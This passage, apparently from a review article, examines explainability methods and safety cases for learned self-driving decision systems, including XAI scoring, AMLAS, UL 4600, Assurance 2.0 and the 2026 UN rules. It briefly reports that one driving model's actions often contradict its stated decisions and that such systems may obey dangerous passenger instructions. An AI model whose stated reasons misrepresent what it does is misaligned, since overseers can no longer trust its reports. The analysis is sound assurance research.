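| Hazard identification | 62.5% | Yes |
| Data management | 50% | Yes |
| Incident investigation | 50% | Yes |
| Safety requirements | 0% | No |
| Verification | 0% | No |
| Runtime monitoring | 0% | No |
| Model development | below 0% | No (reasoning traces score highest) |

Across all 19 criteria, causal graphs score 35 out of 38, causal tracing 25, counterfactuals 17, reasoning traces 15, SHAP 14 and GradCAM 7.

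This is almost the reverse of what researchers use. Priyadershi and colleagues examined two surveys, including Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues' 2024 review of 84 papers, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*. They found SHAP, GradCAM and similar methods throughout model development and verification, but no causal graphs or causal tracing at any stage. Convenience may partly explain SHAP's popularity. The experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed doubted its reliability but said that people often choose it because it is open-source and easy to use.

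### The test on 1,996 driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues then tried SHAP, a causal graph and reasoning traces on one NVIDIA VLA. They used 1,996 recorded clips, each in a clean version and 39 disturbed versions. The disturbances were brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors, mostly at several strengths.

Each method produced the predicted type of output. The paper calls this a sanity check rather than a validation, which is fair, since a method's design determines its type of output and SHAP, for example, could not have returned a graph.

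The causal graph linked only three of the seven disturbances (brightness, darkness and noise) to changes in the trajectory, although a simple comparison of the clean and disturbed runs detected an effect for all seven. Loosening the threshold for drawing an arrow added fog, but not rain, motion blur or blocked sensors. The researchers attribute the gaps to the statistical test that decides where to draw arrows, which worked poorly on data in which most entries for those disturbances were zero. An assessor who took the missing arrow to mean that rain had no effect on the planned path would have been wrong.

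Attempts to diagnose which disturbance was present from its effects further along in the system were right 30.4% of the time. Always guessing the most common disturbance would have been right 30.8% of the time.

SHAP did a little better at pointing to the cause. When the path changed but the trace didn't, the disturbance was among SHAP's five top-ranked features 52.9% of the time. But SHAP ranked the features by their influence on a separate statistical model that predicted how far the path would move, and that model explained only about 12% of the variation.

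In one of these cases, excess brightness changed the planned path as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the graph's learned anomaly signal pointed to a symptom instead of the cause.

Reasoning traces also often stayed the same when the path changed. Among the disturbed runs with the largest path changes, only 48.4% had a change in any part of the trace. Priyadershi and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.99 between stable traces and safe trajectories from the earlier study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, but that correlation is between averages for eight disturbances. The correlation for individual runs was 0.53, which is more relevant to a monitor that has to judge one plan at a time.

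### What "causal" means in a standard

The verdicts depend partly on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. When a standard calls for causal evidence, they take it to mean interventions and counterfactuals in Pearl's sense rather than a well-reasoned engineering account. They acknowledge that other readings would produce criteria more neutral between methods. They also devised the criteria on effect size, confounding and root causes themselves, to formalize what the clauses imply.

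This makes the result less surprising, because a method that outputs arrows will meet a criterion that requires them. But the clauses in question are about the safety analysis as a whole, so no single explanation method would have to output the whole cause-and-effect chain. Engineers have long written such chains by hand, as in an STPA. An engineer could use a heat map to form the hypothesis that the car is reacting to brake lights, test it by removing the brake lights from the scene, and then write down the chain.

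The researchers' main caveat is that an admissible method can still be incorrect. For example, a causal graph receives the full score for having arrows even if the arrows are wrong. Their own test supports this, but the caveat doesn't answer the objection that a low-scoring method might still contribute to a good causal argument.

They also show that the three verdicts hold if any single score changes by one step. But a different reading of the standards would change several scores at once. If an assessor dropped the hazard criteria on effect size and confounding, the causal graph would score 4 out of 4 and the best other method between 1 and 3, so the gap could be from 25% to 75%. The verdict would probably stand, but the gap could fall below the 30% threshold.

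The comparison of clean and disturbed runs also fits the rubric poorly. Priyadershi and colleagues class it as correlational, although it measures the effect of an intervention (Pearl's second level), because the disturbances were deliberately added to otherwise identical clips. For conditions that testers can control, a well-designed experiment may therefore provide better causal evidence than a fitted graph. A graph is more useful when they can't run the experiment, as with a crash that has already happened.

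All four researchers work at NVIDIA and scored the methods themselves. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring and have committed to downgrading any verdict the raters contest.

A method can be useful for screening even if it can't supply the main evidence. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid parts of the camera images to find out which regions three planners relied on, then measured how concentrated those regions were. A score based on these measurements ranked a plan that would cause a collision as riskier than one that wouldn't about 77% of the time. The 10% of scenes with the highest predicted error contained 40% to 42% of the plans with the largest errors. The method takes about three to 21 minutes per scene, so it is too slow to use in a moving car, but it could help engineers decide which recordings to examine first.

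### The right decision for the right reason

*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a joint F1 score that evaluates a model's decision and explanation together. Its dataset has four actions and 21 reasons, and it accepts 33 action-reason pairs as valid. A prediction counts only if both the action and the reason match the human labels, so a model gets no credit for stopping at a red light if it gives a parked car as the reason.

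Hosseini Azad and colleagues say their model makes the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.73% of cases, but this figure is an average F1 score, which gives partial credit, and not a share of cases. If the correct pair is "stop, traffic light" and the model outputs both that pair and "stop, obstacle: car", its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 0.67. Averaged over all images, the model scored 0.487 for pairs, compared with 0.710 for actions alone and 0.551 for reasons alone. When they averaged over the 33 pairs instead, so that rare pairs counted as much as common ones, the score was 0.368.

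Scoring a model's actions and reasons together can reveal mistakes that don't show up when only the actions are scored. In one image, the model correctly predicted a right turn but gave "no lane on the right" as its reason.

The list of valid pairs is generous, though. In 18 of the 33, the reason explains why the car can't change lanes. For example, "Stop, solid line on the left" counts as valid, but a solid line on the left is no reason to stop.

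A bigger problem for an assessor is that the score compares two sets of labels. This model uses its predicted action to predict the reason, but it doesn't use the predicted reason to choose the action. The reason can therefore be right without having influenced the decision. Training the model to predict reasons also barely changed its overall action score, which was 0.713 without reasons and between 0.710 and 0.715 with them.

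Other tests change the reasons a model is given. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tests vision-language models on dilemmas such as whether to overtake a cyclist on a no-passing road. Testers add human reasons, such as safety, legality or efficiency, to the model's instructions and compare its decisions, with and without those reasons, to experts' judgments. This can show that a model responds to reasons people give it, but not which reasons it uses when nobody supplies any.

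Foutter and colleagues describe a training reward that is closer to what an assessor needs. It compares the probability of the model's path given its own reasoning trace with the probability of the same path given traces for other maneuvers. If the path is just as probable given the other traces, the model gets no reward.

### Does explainability make driving worse?

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a widely accepted trade-off between two designs. Modular systems are easier to explain than end-to-end systems, but they perform worse and may be less safe overall. A developer who has already chosen an end-to-end network needs to know whether making that network more explainable would make it drive worse, and recent results suggest that it doesn't have to.

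In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) trained a network so that its internal feature maps would respond to different parts of the image. On one set of simulated routes, its driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9, but stop-sign violations also rose, from 0.09 to 0.14 per kilometer. The researchers explain that most of the stop signs were painted on the road and that the original model often complied only because it drove more slowly. On a public benchmark, the new model again scored higher (70.7 against 58.6), and both models had the same rate of stop-sign violations.

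It is less clear that the new model is easier to explain. In one simulated town, its heat maps covered 30% of the area of relevant objects such as pedestrians and traffic lights, up from 9%. But only about 2% of the highlighted area fell on those objects, the same as before. The highlighted area must therefore have grown considerably, perhaps threefold, and a larger highlight covers more of these objects whether or not the model uses them.

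Motzkus and Bernhard added a layer to GTRS that separates its internal signals into features people can interpret. This lowered the system's driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. They then used the layer to find three features that seemed harmful and switched them off, which raised the score to 0.593. The car became more cautious, and its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. Some of the changes in the overall score may have little to do with explanation, since a larger version of the layer scored 0.552 with nothing switched off.

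Written reasoning may help too. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo R1's path error was 11.8% lower on average when it wrote a trace than when they limited it to a single token. They acknowledge that the model could also generate more tokens when it wrote a trace, so the extra computation may explain the improvement.

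## The safety case for a learned driving decision system

A developer seeking approval for a robotaxi may have a hazard analysis, a proof about its trajectory checker, thousands of simulation results and a year of fleet records. An assessor has to judge whether this evidence shows that the vehicle makes safe decisions. A safety case sets out the reasoning from the evidence to that conclusion, so the assessor can check each step.

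### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car detects an extended stop arm". Evidence is a record that bears on a claim, such as a test log or a proof. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. The context gives the conditions the claim covers, such as the software release and the ODD. Engineers usually draw these parts as a tree with the main claim at the top. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common notation for these trees, uses "goals" for claims and "solutions" for items of evidence.

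Take an invented case for a robotaxi's decision to stay stopped for a school bus. The context is release 12 of the software, on city streets in Texas, without snow. The top claim is that, once stopped for a school bus, the vehicle stays stopped until the bus's signals are off and the path is clear, with at most one wrongful departure per 100,000 stopped buses. The argument is that a wrongful departure would need at least one of five things to go wrong, so the top claim holds if these five claims do:

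| Claim | Evidence | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The written rule matches Texas law and covers the known hazards | A lawyer's review and the STPA requirements | Yes, for hazards the analysts thought of |
| 2. The car detects active signals and remembers them if a truck hides the bus | 20,000 recorded encounters without a miss | No |
| 3. While signals are active in that record, the checker rejects every trajectory that moves the car | A proof of the checker's formula, and tests with bad trajectories | Yes |
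| 4. The brakes hold the car | ISO 26262 work on the brakes | Yes |
| 5. A remote agent can't override a detection | Code review, and tests with wrong answers | Yes |

The evidence for claim 2 is insufficient. By the 3/*n* rule, 20,000 encounters without a miss support an upper bound of about one miss in 6,700 encounters, and that bound is 15 times too high. The top claim therefore lacks support, even though the car passed every test.

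The developer could collect 300,000 encounters or accept a weaker top claim. It could also argue that the learned planner usually waits on its own, even when the checker's detector misses the signals. If the planner wrongly moved off at one bus in 1,000 and its errors were independent of the detector's, the combined rate would be below one in 6 million. But independence would be a sixth claim needing its own evidence, because the planner and the detector may both miss the same unusual bus.

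A missing claim is harder to notice than weak evidence. Without claim 5, the tree would still look complete, but a wrong answer from a remote agent, like the one a Waymo received in Austin, could make the top claim false even if the other four claims were true.

Logged reasoning traces that read "Stop for the school bus" would not support any of the five claims. Tests that replace the text of the traces could turn them into evidence about why the planner waits, but only if the developer's argument depends on the planner's reasons.

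### AMLAS and the learned component

Claim 2 rests on a neural network. The University of York's AMLAS guidance (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers this part of a safety case in six stages. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument. For the stop-arm detector, they would go roughly like this:

1. Scoping: engineers work out what the vehicle needs from the network, given where it will drive and what the rest of the system does with its output.
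2. Safety requirements: they turn that need into measurable limits on performance and robustness, such as a maximum miss rate at each viewing angle and in glare.
3. Data management: they specify what data they need, then show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They keep the data for final verification apart from the data for development.
4. Model learning: they train the network, test it internally and justify their choice of model and training method.
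5. Verification: they test the finished model against the requirements, using the data they had set aside.
6. Deployment: they integrate the network into the vehicle and check that the whole system copes with its errors and with inputs outside the assumed conditions.

The stages let an assessor trace a missed detection on the road back to a particular weakness. If the network misses stop arms at oblique angles, the requirement may have left out viewing angle, the data may have lacked such images, or the verification testing may have been too small to reveal the problem.

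Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) object in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that AMLAS evidence is laborious to produce, that few tools exist to help, and that the method concentrates more on development than on what happens after release. An end-to-end driving network is also harder to scope. It has no separate stop-arm detector, so the learned component is the entire decision system, and its safety requirement is close to the safety case's top claim. At the data stage, engineers would have to argue that their recordings are complete for driving in general.

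### UL 4600 and the whole vehicle

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organization UL, calls for a safety case covering an entire autonomous vehicle and everything that keeps it safe. The case includes passengers, pedestrians, emergency crews, maintenance, software tools and suppliers. Developers must address each topic in the standard's long lists or, where the standard allows, explain why it doesn't apply. The lists help prevent missing claims by reminding developers of things they may have forgotten, such as remote staff or a badly repaired camera. The standard doesn't prescribe a design, a set of road tests or an acceptable level of risk. An independent assessor reviews the finished case.

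The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold tied to a claim. In the school-bus case, the indicator would be wrongful departures per stopped bus, with a threshold of one in 100,000. Suppose the fleet stops for 10,000 buses in a month and wrongly sets off twice. If the claim were true, the expected number of wrongful departures would be 0.1, and the chance of two or more would be about 0.5%. A month of records can therefore refute the claim, even though supporting it would take 300,000 encounters with no wrongful departures.

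The count must be independent of the car's own detector, though, because a car that fails to detect a bus won't log it. Cameras on the buses, like those in Austin, would be a better source.

### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 to make safety cases more rigorous. Its main addition is the defeater, a recorded doubt about a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Chen and colleagues write that developers must address each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk.

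For claim 2, a defeater might be "Every stop arm in the test recordings was clean, and mud could hide one." The developer could answer this doubt by testing muddy stop arms and finding that mud makes no difference. If the detector missed some, the developer would have to improve it or narrow the claim. If muddy arms are rare enough, the developer might instead leave the doubt open and give a reason that an assessor can challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgment.

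Assurance 2.0 also limits each step of the argument to one of five types:

| Type of step | School-bus example |
|---|---|
| Concretion (make a claim more specific) | "Safe around school buses" becomes "at most one wrongful departure per 100,000 stopped buses" |
| Substitution (replace a claim with an equivalent or more useful one) | "Waits on the road" becomes "waits in the simulator" |
| Decomposition (split a claim) | The top claim becomes claims 1 to 5 |
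| Calculation | 300,000 clean encounters support a rate of one in 100,000 |
| Evidence incorporation | A test log supports "no wrongful departures in 300,000 encounters" |

A step may also need a side claim to justify it. For example, the substitution in the table works only if the car responds to a simulated stop arm as it would to a real one. Writing this claim down lets the assessor question it.

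Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve, applied the method to Wayve's AV2.0, a single neural network that performs all the driving tasks. They replaced the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and added a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. They divided the work into requirements, testing and post-deployment, and split these into 15 stages. At each stage, they considered five factors: people, tools, methods, materials (such as datasets and test results) and the organization. They also considered a measurement of the quality of each factor. These ten items at each of 15 stages make at least 150 smaller cases, so they built spreadsheets to hold them.

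Three parts of the result have been published. For the testing staff, the evidence is résumés and a report on whether each person is suitably qualified. For the requirements, it is documents and reviews of them, including a score for the quality of the training data. The post-deployment part lists monitoring and update procedures and audits of those procedures.

This shows how large a full case could become, but it provides little evidence about whether AV2.0 makes good decisions. The published tables list types of evidence but include no driving results or defeaters. A company could fill in all 150 parts and still ship software that prioritizes making way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus. Only the side claim that the requirements are complete and correct would be false, and reviewers could easily miss that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their quality measures are qualitative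 and insufficient for complex evidence.

### When passengers can give instructions

Some VLAs also accept instructions in ordinary language. A passenger running late might tell the car to go around a stopped school bus, and the hazard is that the car would obey. A safety case for a system that does not accept such instructions would not cover it.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose a method called RAISE in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*. Their examples of dangerous instructions include reversing without adequately checking behind the car, and turning, accelerating or overtaking at the wrong moment. They apply the method to SimLingo in the CARLA simulator.

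RAISE begins with a hazard analysis in the style of ISO 26262. The analysis lists five functions of the system, one of which is rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, stopping and reversing. RAISE adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. These have no risk ratings because they involve no hazard.

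The results go into two reusable argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Each template breaks its claim down by driving situation into claims that evidence could support directly. Both templates support the top claim that SimLingo is safe enough to use. The context limits that claim to a car in CARLA with a camera as its sensor, driving among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

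The acceptance claim is needed as well because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the rejection claim. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues justify the acceptance claim on the grounds that the car has to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. There are better reasons on a real road, such as a passenger who feels ill and asks the car to pull over.

They also point out that whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation. "Drive on" is dangerous while the stop arm is out but may be safe ten seconds later, so the rejection claim depends on the same reliable detection of the bus's signals as claim 2.

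The case study shows that people can fill in the templates for one system. The published case is partial and doesn't report how often SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions, so it doesn't establish that SimLingo is safe. Zhang and colleagues found that SimLingo's driving often contradicts its stated decisions, so a written refusal wouldn't be enough evidence, and testers would also have to check what the car does. The templates don't yet cover ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions, which are planned as later work.

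### Bias, confidence and updates

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for supporting evidence and stop when they find it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw up a GSN diagram to document decisions they have already made.

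Defeaters are meant to counter this by making the search for problems part of the job. They help only if somebody searches hard, because a team that never thinks of mud on a stop arm will not write a defeater about it. An independent assessor with a reason to find faults is a better safeguard than a form with a space for doubts. Chen and colleagues themselves list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0.

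A second criticism is that nobody knows how to put a number on confidence in the whole case. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of each of the 150 parts in Chen and colleagues' scheme, and the top claim needs all of them. If the doubts are independent, the confidence in the top claim is

0.99¹⁵⁰ = 0.22.

If 150 doubts of 1% each all come down to one shared assumption, confidence in the whole safety case is 99%. If they overlap as little as possible, it is zero, because the doubts add up to more than 100%. The assessor's judgment of each part is the same either way, so the overall figure depends almost entirely on how the doubts are related, which is rarely known. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat probability as only one way of assessing a safety case. They also want the logic to be sound, the defeaters answered and the remaining risks stated.

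Software updates cause a more practical problem, because a safety case for one release may not hold for the next. In the Waymo recall, a single release changed how cars responded to school buses. Chen and colleagues include impact assessment, retesting and an updated safety case in their post-deployment stages, but they leave the tool that would generate the diagrams automatically to future work.

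Engineers can often show which claims a change to handwritten code affects. Retraining a network, however, can alter its behavior in any situation, so claim 2 would need fresh evidence each time. At 54 seconds per simulation, as in the MoSAFE tests, 300,000 simulated encounters would take 188 days on one computer but less than two days on a hundred, so repeating the simulations is practical. Road evidence accumulates much more slowly, and the developer has to show again that the simulator is a good stand-in for the road with the new network.

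### Why testing alone isn't enough

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence in a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of how it behaves. A simple calculation shows that testing alone can't provide very high confidence.

Suppose a car has waited correctly at *n* stopped buses. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it will also wait correctly at the next *n* is

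(*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1),

or about one half, as Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in 1993. After 300,000 clean encounters, another 300,000 would be a coin toss.

Now suppose engineers understand the design well enough to have a prior confidence *c* that it has no flaw of this kind. Let *x* be the chance that a flawed design would get through *n* buses without failing. Given a clean record at the first *n*, the chance of a clean record at the next *n* is

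[*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*²] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*].

With *c* = 0.9, this is smallest at *x* = 0.487, where it equals 0.974. The chance of another clean run is therefore at least 97%, however often a flawed design would fail. With *c* = 0.5, the chance is still at least 83%. Moderate justified confidence in the design is more useful than a great deal of extra testing.

It is hard to see what could justify even that for a large neural network, because engineers can't follow how it reaches its outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying on learned components as little as possible and guarding them with simpler components that engineers understand. Claim 3 follows this advice, but the checker still gets its information about the bus from a learned detector, so the problem moves to claim 2.

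This standard may be too strict for modest claims. The 300,000 encounters support a rate of one in 100,000 even without knowledge of the design, if the tests resemble real driving. The argument is strongest for very rare outcomes, such as deaths, for which no developer could run enough tests.

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd (2023) examine how doubt can remain in a finished argument's context, in its evidence or in the inference that joins them. In the school-bus case, the streets may include buses that the stated context leaves out. The 20,000 recordings may come mostly from a few routes, which would make the miss rate look better than it is. The five claims may not cover every way of setting off too early.

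Burton and Herd trace these doubts to the complexity of the driving task and its surroundings as well as to the model, so a more transparent network would remove only some of them. They conclude that developers need to combine measurements with qualitative argument and keep revising the safety case once the system is on the road.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which make the safety case central to approval. The rules consist of two parallel texts under different treaties, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

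Regulation 185 is for countries in the 1958 Agreement, including Japan, South Korea and those of the EU. It is binding where a country applies it, and participating countries recognize one another's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, allows six months for objections, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of roughly one month. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027, except in countries that reject it or choose not to apply it yet.

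The GTR is a template for members of the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, China and Canada. Members are expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it, or to explain in writing why they can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Until the United States adopts it, the GTR does not require Waymo to submit a safety case for its American fleet.

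Both texts cover systems that do all the driving, from Level 3 upward. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and poses no unreasonable risk. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes the main duties:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life, which auditors examine
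- a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and real-world data
- monitoring in service, with reports to the authorities on safety-related incidents and failures
- equipment in the vehicle that records safety-relevant data

A session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes the texts as relying more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits learned systems, which could pass any fixed list of tests and still fail in situations the tests don't cover. It also makes the assessment depend heavily on whether the assessor can spot a missing claim.

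For driving decisions, the rules require the system to obey traffic law, avoid collisions and respond safely in normal, critical and failure situations. A car that drove past a stopped school bus would therefore break them even if it hit nobody. The rules are less definite about how much better than other drivers the system must be. Draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to define a competent and careful driver, as long as they explain their method. Because human drivers also pass stopped school buses, a benchmark drawn from ordinary traffic data could be far too lenient on this behavior unless the manufacturer selected the data carefully.

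Other draft guidance, collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), is relevant to the decision failures in Waymo's recalls. The system needs a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police and other road-safety agents, which may include remote help. Developers should judge how well their scenarios cover environments, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, because covering any one of these is not enough. Assessors can use the claims in the safety case to choose their own tests, inside or outside the ODD. An assessor who doubted claim 2 could have a bus wait at the mouth of a side street and see what the car does.

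The accounts by Inside Global Tech, Gardner and UN News mention no duty to explain ordinary driving decisions. The closest requirement is in the draft guidance on collisions during approval testing. The manufacturer must find and explain the root cause and, if the system contributed, show how it has dealt with the causes before approval. A reasoning trace is unlikely to meet that requirement without tests of its faithfulness.

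The working group accepted a proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), to make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event. The images could help investigators determine whether a stop arm was visible. They wouldn't show what the software predicted or which trajectories it considered, information NHTSA had to request from Waymo. There may also be no images if a car passes a bus without a collision or another trigger.

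The working group has left several matters for later, including remote assistance, which the first versions don't address, and improvements to the safety-case requirements. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Such a plan would help when one software release causes thousands of cars to make the same bad decision. The agenda listed on GlobalAutoRegs for the group's next session, in The Hague from December 7 to 11, includes safety-case provisions and end-to-end systems.
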